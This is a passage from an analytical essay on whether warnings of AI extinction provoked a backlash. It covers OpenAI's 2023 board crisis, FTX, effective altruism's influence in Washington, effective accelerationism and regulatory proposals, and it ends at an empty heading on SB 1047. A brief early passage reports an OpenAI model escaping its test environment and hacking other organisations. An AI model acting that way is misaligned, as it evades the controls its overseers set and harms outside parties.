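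By September 2026, a new warning of extinction was getting more attention than Hinton's had in May 2023, whereas the charge of crying wolf implies that repeated warnings get less. Fortune (2026) contrasts the muted response to Hinton, when most people were still marvelling at ChatGPT, with the reaction three years later from Bernie Sanders on the left, Ted Cruz on the right and more than 100 million accounts on X. It exaggerates a little in treating the subject as nearly absent from the Senate before then, since Blumenthal had raised human extinction at a hearing in July 2023.

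The evidence was part of what had changed. The models of 2026 were far more capable than GPT-5, and some had misbehaved outside the laboratory, including the OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and hacked other organisations. This made it harder to defend two claims from 2025, daveshap's that there were "no signs that it's becoming more dangerous" and Sacks's that models had no aims of their own.

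An incident like this can outweigh several quiet years. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that such an escape has an 80% chance of happening if the warnings are broadly right and a 40% chance if they are not, since careless engineering could also cause one. If one happened, someone whose confidence in the warnings had slipped from 50% to 49% over three quiet years would move up to about 66%. But the escape is evidence only that AI is hard to control. A sceptic could accept that and still doubt that such a system could kill everyone.

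## The OpenAI board crisis and the standing of effective altruism

AI safety's reputation also depended on how people associated with it acted. On 17 November 2023, two weeks after the Bletchley summit, OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, and within five days it agreed to take him back. Some investors and commentators concluded that effective altruists who were afraid of AI had almost destroyed the industry's best-known company. If they were right, the fear behind the warnings damaged AI safety's reputation in a way that more careful wording could not have prevented.

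### Five days in November

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. It restructured in 2019 to raise capital, but the nonprofit's board kept control. Before the firing, the board had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, the president Greg Brockman and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were independent directors who held no shares: Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University.

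OpenAI's nonprofit board could fire Altman without showing that he was bad for business, because a nonprofit, unlike an ordinary company, has no owners whose interests its directors must look after. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified in 2026 that a nonprofit's directors owe their loyalty to its mission and may dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing it. He was an expert witness for Elon Musk, who was suing OpenAI, and charged $1,500 an hour, Piedmont Exedra reports. But OpenAI (2023) had described the board's duty in much the same way when it announced the firing.

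The announcement said that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had made it harder for the directors to do their job. It gave no example and mentioned no danger from AI, though it did refer to OpenAI's mission. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Brockman lost his seat as chairman and resigned as president in response, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI has ‘full confidence’ in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* (2024).

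Murati soon began working to bring Altman back, and the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, former head of the streaming site Twitch. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to resign and follow Altman to Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report. Sutskever, who had voted to fire Altman, also signed it. He later testified that he wanted to keep the company from being destroyed, according to *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026).

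The board decided on 21 November to rehire Altman and Brockman. Toner and McCauley left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a technology executive, became chairman, and Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary, also joined.

### How the firing came to look like a coup

People were using the word "coup" within hours of the firing. SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) had it in the headline that day, and McCauley testified that she and other directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to tell them, "There's been an evil coup". Neither of these attributed the firing to fear of AI. But the directors explained so little that people had to guess at their motives, and many based their guesses on who the directors were.

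Toner was the easiest to cast as a conspirator. Her research centre at Georgetown got almost all its money from Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of AI safety in the EA movement. In October she had published an article that criticised OpenAI and praised its rival Anthropic. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, a partial record of his sworn testimony in October 2025, Sutskever considered this close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director and at one point supported removing her from the board. He also recalled a meeting after the firing at which executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with the mission. He recalled Toner answering, in effect, that the company's destruction would be consistent with the mission.

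This must have sounded fanatical to employees who stood to lose their jobs and the value of their shares. It is also a correct reading of the rules they worked under, since a nonprofit created to make AI benefit humanity might in some circumstances have to give up its company. Sutskever told the lawyers he could imagine such circumstances, but that the board crisis was "definitely" not one of them.

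Shear also fitted the theory, because he had said publicly that AI development should slow down. He wrote on X that week that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety, but the theory persisted. Vinod Khosla, an OpenAI investor, argued in an article for The Information that the directors had misapplied effective altruism and might have set back the benefits of AI. Khosla had a large sum at stake in the company, so his anger is easy to explain without the extinction warnings.

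Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, had no such stake. On 24 November he wrote that he had been "a fan of Effective Altruism" but it had become "cultish", Techdirt reports. He would still gladly fund work that saved African lives, but did not want to pay "techies to fret about AI turning us into paperclips". (The paperclips come from a thought experiment about an AI that pursues a trivial goal and harms everyone in the process.) By one calculation, which assumes that preventing a death from malaria costs $5,000, the half a billion dollars that EA funders had spent on AI risk could have saved 100,000 lives.

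Pinker had already dismissed fears of runaway AI in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, so the warnings of 2023 did not make him a sceptic. Although he looks like a sympathiser who turned away, his case therefore does not support the claim that the warnings caused a backlash. He was complaining about how the movement spent its money, and his remark does not mention OpenAI's board.

### Why the directors did it

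In December 2023 a committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents, and OpenAI published a summary of their findings in March 2024. The lawyers attributed the firing to a loss of trust between the board and Altman. They found that it "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security", or out of concerns about the pace of development or the company's finances. They concluded that the old board had acted within its powers, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". They also found that the directors had acted hastily, without warning key stakeholders, making a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond.

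According to Fortune (2024), the summary of the report ended speculation that Altman had done something nefarious. OpenAI had an interest in saying that its products were not the problem, and it did not publish the full report. Its account is credible mainly because the people who fired Altman give much the same one.

Most of their testimony comes from Musk's lawsuit. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competing AI company, sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and Brockman had betrayed OpenAI's charitable purpose. On 18 May 2026 an advisory jury found after two hours that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted the finding, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The jury did not rule on the merits, Fortune (2026) reports. The trial therefore did not settle why the board fired Altman, but several of those involved testified under oath.

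Toner testified that there was "no one single cause" but a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. According to Robertson and Lopatto (2026), she said she had learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter and was not surprised, because she was used to the board knowing little. McCauley described "repeated crisis events" and said the directors doubted they could trust what Altman told them. According to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*, Altman spoke of "misunderstandings" and said he "was not trying to deceive the board".

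The best evidence of motive is a 52-page memo that Sutskever sent the independent directors before the firing. He used disappearing email because he was afraid the memo would leak. On its first page, he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying, undermining his execs, and pitting his execs against one another". Sutskever thought the board should dismiss Altman. He testified that he had been considering this for at least a year, but that it was not feasible until several directors had left and most of the remaining ones were "not obviously friendly with Sam". If his memory is right, he was already considering the dismissal by November 2022, at least four months before the pause letter.

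The memo was weaker as proof of misconduct. Most of its screenshots came from Murati, and Sutskever said it did not occur to him to check her stories with the other people in them. Murati testified that Altman told different people opposite things and was "creating chaos", but also that she wanted him to stay as chief executive and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

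The directors' complaints did involve safety, as one of the subjects on which colleagues said Altman had misled them. Murati testified that Altman wrongly told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the company's internal safety board (Dupré 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). Sutskever's memo included a dispute about that board and GPT-4 Turbo, although he admitted in 2025 that he had not known whether Altman wanted the model reviewed. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* lists the deployment of GPT-4 in India among the directors' red flags.

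These episodes are consistent with WilmerHale's finding. The directors fired Altman because they thought they could not rely on him to tell them if a particular product was dangerous or progress was too fast, not because they thought either was true. McCauley also said that the stakes for AI safety were about to get much higher, so worry about future systems probably made her less willing to put up with a chief executive she distrusted. A board that never thought about extinction could have fired him over the same complaints, though it might have been more patient.

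The merger talks with Anthropic are the strongest point in favour of the coup theory, but they are poor evidence of a plan. They were extremely brief and began on the weekend after the firing, when the board urgently needed someone to run the company. The board discussed letting Anthropic merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. Dario and Daniela Amodei, who led Anthropic, had left OpenAI in 2020 over how to run an AI company given the technology's risks, and the deal might have put Dario Amodei in charge of both companies, Drew reports. Sutskever opposed the merger and recalled that the other directors, Toner most of all, were "a lot more supportive". Toner has publicly called this false, saying that she did not bring about the call with Anthropic and does not remember the others supporting a merger, according to the Marketing AI Institute.

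### A failure of governance

The directors badly misjudged how employees would react. WilmerHale found that they expected the firing to ease internal management problems and did not foresee that it would destabilise the company. Sutskever had expected the staff not to "feel strongly either way". He attributed the rushed process to the board's inexperience "in board matters".

OpenAI's structure had a weakness that more experienced directors might have spotted. The founders had made sure that investors could not vote the board out, but they had not protected it from employees, many of whom owned equity and so had much the same interests as the investors. Once Microsoft was ready to hire everyone who left, the directors could lose the company's staff even if they kept control of the nonprofit. Altman later called this a governance failure. He said on a podcast that lawyers raised at the trial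 that the board had the legal power to fire him, but "in practice it didn't quite work" (California Insider reports the exchange).

AI safety advocates had hoped that OpenAI's nonprofit board could restrain the company, but the crisis left them with less influence there. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the ones who left. In March 2024 Altman rejoined the board, and OpenAI added three directors who had held senior posts at the Gates Foundation, Sony and the grocery company Instacart. OpenAI also set up a whistleblower hotline and tightened its conflict-of-interest policy.

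Sutskever resigned in 2024 and founded the company Safe Superintelligence. That year OpenAI also disbanded its superalignment team, which worked on keeping future AI under human control, and the AGI Readiness team, where Campbell worked. She could have applied for other jobs at OpenAI but saw none that would let her continue the work, so she left. The crisis may not be the main reason for these losses. Campbell said OpenAI had been turning from research towards commercial products throughout her time there, and Sutskever said he left because he had "a big new vision". OpenAI still has a nonprofit board, but Olson (2026), in *OpenAI Has the Person to Curb Its Wild Spending*, sees little chance of another dramatic dismissal and says the current members are putting more pressure on the company to deliver returns.

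None of this is strong evidence about the effect of the extinction warnings. Altman had signed the extinction statement, so the two sides were not divided over whether the risk was real. Sutskever seems to have wanted to remove him since before the pause letter, and the complaints in the memo would have been the same if nobody had published the letter or the statement. The firing did harm AI safety, but because of how the directors acted and what they failed to explain. Less talk of extinction in the spring of 2023 would not have helped them on 17 November, but a convincing public account of Altman's alleged dishonesty might have.

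The warnings probably affected how people interpreted the crisis. After eight months of headlines about extinction, "people afraid of AI" were an obvious group to blame for an unexplained decision at an AI company. This supports the shaping version of the backlash argument, in which the warnings influenced whom opponents attacked. Even here, the warnings' contribution is uncertain, because effective altruism was already in disgrace for another reason.

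### FTX

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt on 11 November 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was the most famous effective altruist and had said he was making money to give it away, but much of that money was later found to belong to his customers. A New York jury convicted him of fraud on 2 November 2023, while ministers were meeting at Bletchley Park and fifteen days before OpenAI's board fired Altman.

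FTX is as clear an independent cause as any in this history. Bankman-Fried's crimes were unrelated to what anyone said about AI in 2023, and they would have damaged the movement's reputation even if the pause letter had never appeared. The damage extended to AI safety in particular because FTX's charitable arm, the Future Fund, had helped fund work on extinction risk. Journalists and investors could now explain effective altruism to people who had never heard of it by naming Bankman-Fried, a convicted fraudster.

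### The advisers in Washington

In October 2023, a month before the board crisis, Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, which described effective altruism as "made famous by disgraced FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried". The article was about Open Philanthropy, which gets most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit it had helped to create in 2022. Three senators who were Chuck Schumer's main lieutenants on AI each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. So did Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed licences for advanced AI, and his fellow had come straight from OpenAI.

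The think tanks received much larger sums. Open Philanthropy had granted Toner's centre at Georgetown $97 million since 2019, and in the spring of 2023 it gave the RAND Corporation more than $15 million for research on AI and biosecurity. That April a RAND researcher, Jeff Alstott, circulated a detailed plan for licensing AI, which he said he had shared with about 40 congressional staff. He asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet because, RAND said, it was not final.

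In Politico's report, Tim Stretton, of a group that monitors the government, said fellows should not work on issues in which their funders have an interest. Open Philanthropy had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. Researchers such as Deborah Raji of Berkeley feared that the network would distract Congress from bias and misinformation, and that licences would entrench the largest companies. Open Philanthropy replied that it had not chosen or placed the fellows, that it also funded people who did not share its worries about catastrophe, and that licences would burden the richest companies most. Horizon said it did not screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk, but Open Philanthropy had said in a 2022 document that the programme would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks.

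Congressional offices often take fellows paid by outside organisations, because they have few technical experts. The practice was legal, and other groups, including the American Association for the Advancement of Science, also funded fellows. But many readers who learned about the network from the press thought it was secret. Lazzaro (2023), summarising the report for Fortune four days later, wrote that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence across Washington".

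The extinction warnings were more closely connected to this story than to FTX or the firing of Altman. Open Philanthropy had been building the network for years, but the network became news when Congress began to consider laws its members favoured. The article connects it to the extinction statement through a $5.2 million grant to the Center for AI Safety. Senator Mitt Romney said testimony from Alstott and others "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". The warnings drew hostile attention in this case because officials were listening to them. Still, the charge that billionaires were paying for congressional staff would have been damaging whatever the staff believed about AI.

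Conservative outlets took up the story with a different complaint. The researchers Politico quoted wanted Congress to address the harm AI was already doing, but the Daily Caller News Foundation wrote about a "left-wing billionaire-backed" organisation. The charge was still being made in 2025, when the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* traced Horizon's money to Open Philanthropy and noted that effective altruists tended to favour controls on chip exports to China. By then, opponents of AI regulation could use the term "effective altruist" to suggest fraud, a boardroom plot or Democratic money without discussing whether AI might kill anyone.

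## Effective accelerationism and the techno-optimist manifestos

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, took its name from effective altruism as a joke. A Twitter user called Beff Jezos, a pun on the name of Amazon's founder, announced the movement in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT and ten months before the pause letter. In December 2023 Forbes identified him, against his will, as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on machine learning at a large technology company. The 2023 warnings did not start e/acc, which predates them, but its founders were mocking people who already worried about AI, so earlier warnings may have provoked them. The 2023 warnings may explain how the movement spread from a few engineers to some of the best-known investors in America.

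### What the founders were against

Early in the pandemic, Verdon and a few other pseudonymous users began talking late at night on Twitter Spaces, the site's live audio rooms. Many of them worked for big technology companies and were frustrated by how little those companies attempted, according to Nadia Asparouhova's history of the movement, *Tech Strikes Back* (The New Atlantis, 2024).

The best record of their motives is diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), a transcript of a conversation on 3 March 2023, about three weeks before the pause letter. Verdon and a co-founder who called himself bayeslord spoke with Marc Andreessen, whose firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) is one of the largest investors in start-ups. Verdon said the group began by "ripping on EAs and AI safety", and more broadly on the "hall monitors" who want to run other people's lives. Effective altruism was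 popular, he said, so "we decided to troll them a bit". He also said that some gifted friends had become depressed about the future after reading too much Yudkowsky, and that he wanted to spread something more cheerful.

Bayeslord pointed to a 2019 paper by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom on the "vulnerable world hypothesis", the idea that some future invention might let a few people destroy civilisation. Bostrom discussed worldwide surveillance and a much stronger global government as ways to prevent this. Bayeslord, who admitted he was paraphrasing heavily, took that as a recommendation and said, "I just don't want to live in a panopticon". He and Verdon discussed the paper, apparently in January 2022, while Sam Bankman-Fried was gaining political influence, and Bayeslord began to think such a government might really arrive.

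So AI safety writing did help to create these opponents, which counts in favor of the general idea behind the backlash argument. But that writing dated from 2019 and earlier, and the proposed remedy frightened bayeslord more than the claim of danger. He already knew of proposals to license the training of models and to regulate chips, and called them a "massive risk", more than two months before Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency. Staying silent in 2023 could not have prevented that reaction. Verdon also described a motive that had little to do with safety, saying e/acc was "cooked up" when talented engineers felt "crushed by top-down bureaucracy" at their companies.

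### The argument from physics and markets

Verdon and bayeslord set out their philosophy on 10 July 2022 in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. They named their opponents as "anti-AGI factions of EA", "AGI alarmists" and "proponents of deceleration". Their argument against these groups has four steps.

Jezos and bayeslord begin with a theory by the physicist Jeremy England, called dissipative adaptation. When an outside source of energy drives matter, as sunlight drives the surface of the Earth, the matter can rearrange itself in ways that absorb more of that energy and turn it into heat. They conclude that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter has become good at this, and they treat life, evolution and intelligence as examples. They extend the idea to companies and states, which compete for resources as organisms do. In their view, capitalism is a form of intelligence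 because it moves resources to whoever makes the best use of them. They also argue that such a system adapts faster when it contains more variety, and that regulation reduces variety. Finally, they urge people to follow the "will of the universe" and speed the process up.

The first step claims more than the physics supports. England's theory builds on a result called the Crooks fluctuation theorem:

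P(σ) / P_reverse(−σ) = exp(σ)

Here σ is the entropy, roughly the disorder, that a process produces, measured in natural units. A process that produces 10 units is about 22,000 times as likely as the same process running backwards, which is why eggs do not unscramble. But the theorem only compares a process with its own reversal, so it does not rank different futures by how much energy they use. England's formula for comparing two outcomes also includes terms for how much energy each outcome stores and how easily matter can reach it, which can outweigh the rest. Intelligence is also not required to turn energy into heat quickly, since a forest fire does so without it.

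The argument about variety rests on a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher, that average fitness rises in proportion to how much fitness varies. Suppose three firms start at the same size and multiply their size each year by 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1. After a year the fastest-growing firm has a larger share of the market, so the average growth factor, weighted by size, has risen from 1 to about 1.007. With more varied factors of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, it rises to about 1.17. But "fitness" here means only growth, however a firm achieves it. The calculation also assumes that a firm that fails harms only itself. More variety would bring more danger if one failure could destroy the whole market, which is the case that people who warn about AI have in mind.

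The founders' most plausible argument, an old one in economics, is that officials know too little to steer a complex society in detail. This is a fair objection to regulators who try to plan how a technology will develop over decades. But if nobody can predict how a complex society will develop, the founders cannot know that leaving it alone will end well.

The founders also leap from what the universe tends to do to what people ought to do. One reader replied under the post with a story about a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because it is the will of the universe that her nutrients return to the soil. The founders could answer that they value intelligence for its own sake, and they do write that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". Verdon thinks minds will have to leave biology behind to reach the stars. This is a disagreement with AI safety about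 values, since someone who would be content for machines to succeed humanity has a reason to reject the warnings even if he finds them accurate.

### Older roots

The founders credit Nick Land, a British philosopher who from the 1990s described capitalism and technology as a single process that reinforces itself and escapes human control. Some writers on the left hoped to speed capitalism up until it broke, but in the March conversation Andreessen called himself an "un-ironic accelerationist", meaning that he wanted more growth because growth was good. Amjad Masad, who runs the software company Replit, pointed out that Land's process might serve only "the alien intelligence called capitalism". Andreessen later borrowed Land's phrase "techno-capital machine" but insisted that it "works for us".

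Older accelerationists noticed how much had changed. Xenogothic's *Effective Accelerationism* (2023), a post by one of them, calls the new movement "a centrist accelerationism", which was meant as an insult. Garry Tan, the president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, had described the movement in similar terms, calling himself a moderate Democrat and e/acc nonpartisan. In an informal Twitter poll that Asparouhova cites, supporters split about evenly between left and right.

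Effective accelerationism (e/acc) also grew out of Silicon Valley's libertarianism. Programmers had long fought for the right to publish their code, including encryption code, which the United States treated as a munition and restricted from export. In the 1990s the extropians, an online group of technological optimists, discussed uploading minds, nanotechnology and settling space. A sympathiser writes in Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* that e/acc is "really about all the things we used to discuss" on the extropians' mailing lists. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) also traces accelerationism to Silicon Valley's libertarian ethos. People with these beliefs would probably have opposed a licensing agency for AI whatever reason its supporters gave.

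### Andreessen before AI was the issue

Andreessen's record is easier to follow than the founders', because he had been publishing essays under his own name for years. In April 2020, when American hospitals were short of masks and ventilators, he wrote *It's Time to Build* for a16z, blaming inertia, a lack of will and regulatory capture, in which established companies bend the rules to keep out competitors. Technology Liberation Front's *Barriers to a Builder's Movement* (2020), written within days, notes that he appealed to both left and right, and quotes his complaint of "smug complacency" throughout Western life. A year later he published a more cheerful essay, "Technology Saves the World", which Stratechery, Ben Thompson's technology business newsletter, contrasts with the first. By March 2022 he was calling for 1,000 new nuclear power stations, according to Nucleation Capital (2023),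 a nuclear energy investment firm.

In the conversation of 3 March 2023 he applied the same outlook to AI. He said that worry about extinction was "saturating through the big AI companies", and he compared the people who wrote about it to Lenin, an obscure writer until a government found a use for him. He thought the danger of their ideas becoming law was greater than most people realised, especially in Europe. When Masad asked how to fight this, one of his suggestions was to "settle in for a long war".

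The 2023 warnings came between that conversation and his two famous texts that year, so comparing the conversation with the texts helps show what the warnings changed.

| Subject | Conversation, 3 March | Essay, 6 June | Manifesto, 16 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | A belief spreading inside AI companies | The first of five risks he discusses, and one of four he rejects | One of 12 names for a campaign against technology |
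| Violence | Compares believers with the Unabomber, who posted bombs to people in technology | Airstrikes on data centres, nuclear war | Not mentioned |
| Who gains from regulation | Large established companies | "Bootleggers", including paid experts on AI risk | Monopolies and cartels |
| Political parallel | Communism | Apocalyptic cults, censorship of social media | Communism |
| Foreign rivals | Verdon fears that China could cut off supplies of metals and chips | China, "the single greatest risk" | Unnamed "autocratic rivals" |

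### The essay of June 2023

a16z published "Why AI Will Save the World" a week after the extinction statement. Andreessen described the public debate as a moral panic and divided those behind it into "Baptists" and "Bootleggers". The terms come from Prohibition. Baptists wanted alcohol banned because they thought it sinful, while bootleggers were happy to see it banned because they made money selling it illegally. In AI, he argued, the Baptists sincerely fear disaster, and the bootleggers are executives who want rules that keep out competitors. He added that some apparent Baptists were bootleggers too, because universities and think tanks paid them "to be doomers".

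Andreessen was himself a bootlegger by that test, since his firm invested in AI companies that regulation might hold back. The essay ends with a promise to back as many AI engineers as possible. These investments gave him a reason to oppose licences no matter who had asked for them, though they do not make him insincere.

Andreessen's main argument against extinction is that AI is mathematics and code, which people own and control. It "doesn't have goals", he wrote, because it is not alive. This doesn't answer the argument made by Stuart Russell and others, which requires only a system that acts effectively towards some result, as a chess program does when it plays to win. Andreessen is more convincing when he asks what evidence could show the fear to be wrong, and how anyone would know that the danger was near. He also argues that terrorism and other crimes committed with AI are already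 illegal, and that governments should use AI to defend against them.

Andreessen's own explanation is the most direct evidence that the warnings provoked him. *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’* (Shin, 2023) reports that he told Thompson's podcast he had written the essay because a "hysterical freakout has arrived in Washington". Senators had questioned Altman about licences three weeks before the essay appeared. The warnings do seem to have prompted the essay by winning politicians' attention, but they can hardly have changed his mind, because he had been expecting a long war since March.

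The warnings also gave Andreessen material for his case against AI safety. In March, he could only speculate about what people might do if they believed the world was ending. By June, he could cite Yudkowsky's article in TIME, and he mentioned airstrikes on data centres twice to argue that a whole field had become a cult "calling for physical violence". Hardly any of the people who signed the two statements of 2023 had proposed anything like this. Yudkowsky's article overreached in the sense that it demanded more than was politically possible at the time, and it made everyone else's warnings easier to dismiss.

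Much of the essay, however, is about an older dispute over content moderation. Andreessen, who sat on Meta's board, wrote that he had had "a front row seat" as governments and activists pressed social media companies to remove hate speech and misinformation. He expected the same people to censor AI. He also mixed up the two camps' terms, writing that "AI alignment" had become the term of those who worry about offensive output. It mainly refers to making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, which is the central technical problem for those who fear extinction.

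### The manifesto of October 2023

Most of *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023) is praise for markets, energy and economic growth, and AI takes up only part of a section on intelligence. There Andreessen writes that any slowing of AI "will cost lives", and that preventing an AI that could have saved someone "is a form of murder". He is plainly answering people who wanted a pause, although he does not mention the pause letter, the extinction statement or anyone who signed them.

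Critics most often quoted the passage headed "The Enemy". In it, Andreessen describes a campaign of demoralisation "against technology and against life" and lists 12 names under which it has operated, starting with "existential risk". Several others, such as sustainability, de-growth and the precautionary principle, come from environmental policy. Most of the rest come from corporate ethics, including ESG (environmental, social and governance standards for investors) and the "trust and safety" work of moderating social media. He says the campaign has lasted six decades, which would mean it began long before anyone in this dispute had warned about AI.

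Andreessen's list of enemies would make nearly as much sense without its first entry, "existential risk". Fortune (2023) described the manifesto as a defence of libertarian capitalism and a tirade against institutions and risk management, without particular emphasis on AI. Of the enemies, Andreessen writes most about the precautionary principle, the rule that people should not adopt a technology until they have good reason to think it safe. He says its inventors meant to stop civilian nuclear power, though historians usually trace it to West German policy on air pollution in the 1970s. Jason Hausenloy (2025), an AI policy researcher, writes that the regulation of nuclear power "scarred" accelerationists, and that they hear in effective altruists' warnings the arguments environmentalists once made about reactors.

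A critic at Slow Boring, a politics newsletter, found a simple fallacy in the manifesto. Technological progress has done people enormous good overall, but it does not follow that every technology does. Both sides can cite nuclear technology, since Andreessen can point out that fear of reactors left the world burning coal, and his opponents can reply that nobody wants a free market in nuclear weapons.

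### How "doomer" and "decel" spread

"Doomer" is older than the argument about AI. In the 2000s, people on internet forums about oil shortages used it for those who expected civilisation to collapse. The founding notes of July 2022 use neither "doomer" nor "decel" and refer to opponents as "alarmists" and "proponents of deceleration". By 3 March 2023, the founders and their guests were using both words freely. One participant asked, "What are the current policies and proposals of decels?", and nobody needed the term explained. Verdon also said "doomercel", which recalls "incel", internet slang for a resentful man without a girlfriend. So at least this circle was using the insults before the pause letter.

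Andreessen's June essay brought the word "doomer" to a much larger public and broadened its meaning. He applied it to people who fear extinction, people who fear misinformation and "automation-kills-jobs doomers". The following day, Fortune (2023) described the arguments he attacked as "doomer" myths, still in quotation marks. The word had meant people who expect the end of the world, but it could now refer to almost anyone who wanted AI regulated, including critics such as Gebru who rejected talk of extinction. Introducing an interview with Verdon, the investor Joe Lonsdale wrote that Verdon had started e/acc to counter "the degrowth and doomer movements", again linking AI safety to environmentalism. Two years after Andreessen's essay, David Sacks, by then a White House adviser, was using the word "Doomer".

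"Decel" stayed mostly within the technology world. Studio Dirt, a newsletter on internet culture, lists it with "safetycels" among the many labels used on technology Twitter. It describes people who want a pause more accurately, but an outsider would have to ask what it meant.

### An audience and an opponent

If the warnings drew people to e/acc, its following should have grown soon after March and May 2023, but there is little evidence of when it grew. In Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, Molly White, who writes critically about the technology industry, writes that the phrase entered the mainstream with the OpenAI board crisis that November. Andreessen had already listed both founders' Twitter accounts among the "patron saints" of his manifesto, and Forbes published Verdon's name within weeks of the crisis. All three events came more than four months after the extinction statement,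 and each would have brought the movement publicity by itself.

Asparouhova offers a different explanation for e/acc's popularity. Many of the technologists who took up the label did not work on AI. In her view, even before the warnings they were tired of the hostility their industry had faced since the 2016 election, when politicians and journalists began to blame it for misinformation, loneliness and Donald Trump. Investment in start-ups had also fallen sharply from its peak. After years of criticism, they were drawn to a movement that treated engineers as heroes. But she also thinks e/acc was a reaction to technologists who were afraid of their own work, and her main examples are the pause letter and the extinction statement.

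Some of the demand for rules that Andreessen complained about in June 2023 may itself have been a backlash against e/acc. In a Twitter conversation that March, the musician Grimes told the movement's founders, "You are freaking people out", and said they were causing people at nonprofits to panic and press for regulation.

The warnings helped accelerationism mainly by giving it a more prominent opponent. In 2022 the founders were making fun of a philosophical subculture that few people outside technology had heard of. A year later they could say they were resisting Nobel-calibre scientists, the heads of three leading AI companies and a Senate subcommittee, which made the same jokes seem much more important. ChatGPT would have given them an audience anyway, because so many people were now arguing about AI. Without the warnings, they would probably have focused more on censorship, bureaucracy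 and "woke" chatbots, which already annoyed them in March. This suggests that the warnings shaped the backlash more than they caused it. It is also unclear how much the accelerationists' rhetoric mattered, because a manifesto cannot block legislation, and Andreessen's later influence in Washington owed at least as much to the money he and his firm put into elections.

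## Proposals for pauses, licences and liability

Companies usually fight rules that would cost them money, whatever the reason given for them. Between 2023 and 2025, people worried about extinction proposed several such rules for AI. The opposition to AI safety may therefore have been opposition to those rules, and it might have been just as strong if their supporters had talked only about hackers and power cuts. SB 1047, the Californian bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, is the best test because its opponents put their reasons in writing, and because a year later California passed a law that addressed much the same dangers at a lower cost to companies.

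### From a pause to a reporting duty

The six-month pause was the most drastic of the early proposals, but it would have applied only to what the Future of Life Institute called "a very small pool" of developers. They would have lost half a year of work on their next models. No laboratory paused and no legislature took up the idea, so companies never had to organise against it.

OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2023), proposed licences, which would have lasted longer than a pause, but in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* he also offered registration as an alternative. Besides Graham and Welch, the senators who supported a new agency included the Democrats Richard Durbin and Cory Booker, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Blumenthal told reporters that Altman was "night and day compared to other CEOs", according to Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*. That September,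 Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley outlined a law that included licences, but Congress did not pass such a law.

Other proposals would have restricted open-weight models, whose developers publish the numbers that make up the model so that anyone can download and alter it. Because developers cannot recall such a model or see what people do with it, several groups wanted to ban open release above a compute threshold. Ordinary models soon passed some of these thresholds. According to Techdirt, the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, wanted to combine licences with a clampdown on open models and criminal liability for developers. In July 2024, a federal agency advised against restricting open models for the time being and recommended monitoring them.

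President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required much less. A company training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations had to tell the government, describe how it protected the model from theft, and hand over the results of its safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report them to the government. Nobody needed permission to train or release a model, and no known model had yet reached the threshold.

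Business groups would accept this approach, at least when the alternative was worse for them. The California Chamber of Commerce led a coalition against SB 1047. In March 2024, a few weeks after the bill was introduced, CalChamber (2024) argued that legislators should let the federal AI Safety Institute finish its work first. That August the chamber cited guidance issued under Biden's order as proof that the federal government was already acting. These opponents were using one product of the AI safety movement to argue against another. That is easier to explain by cost than by disgust at talk of extinction.

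### What SB 1047 required

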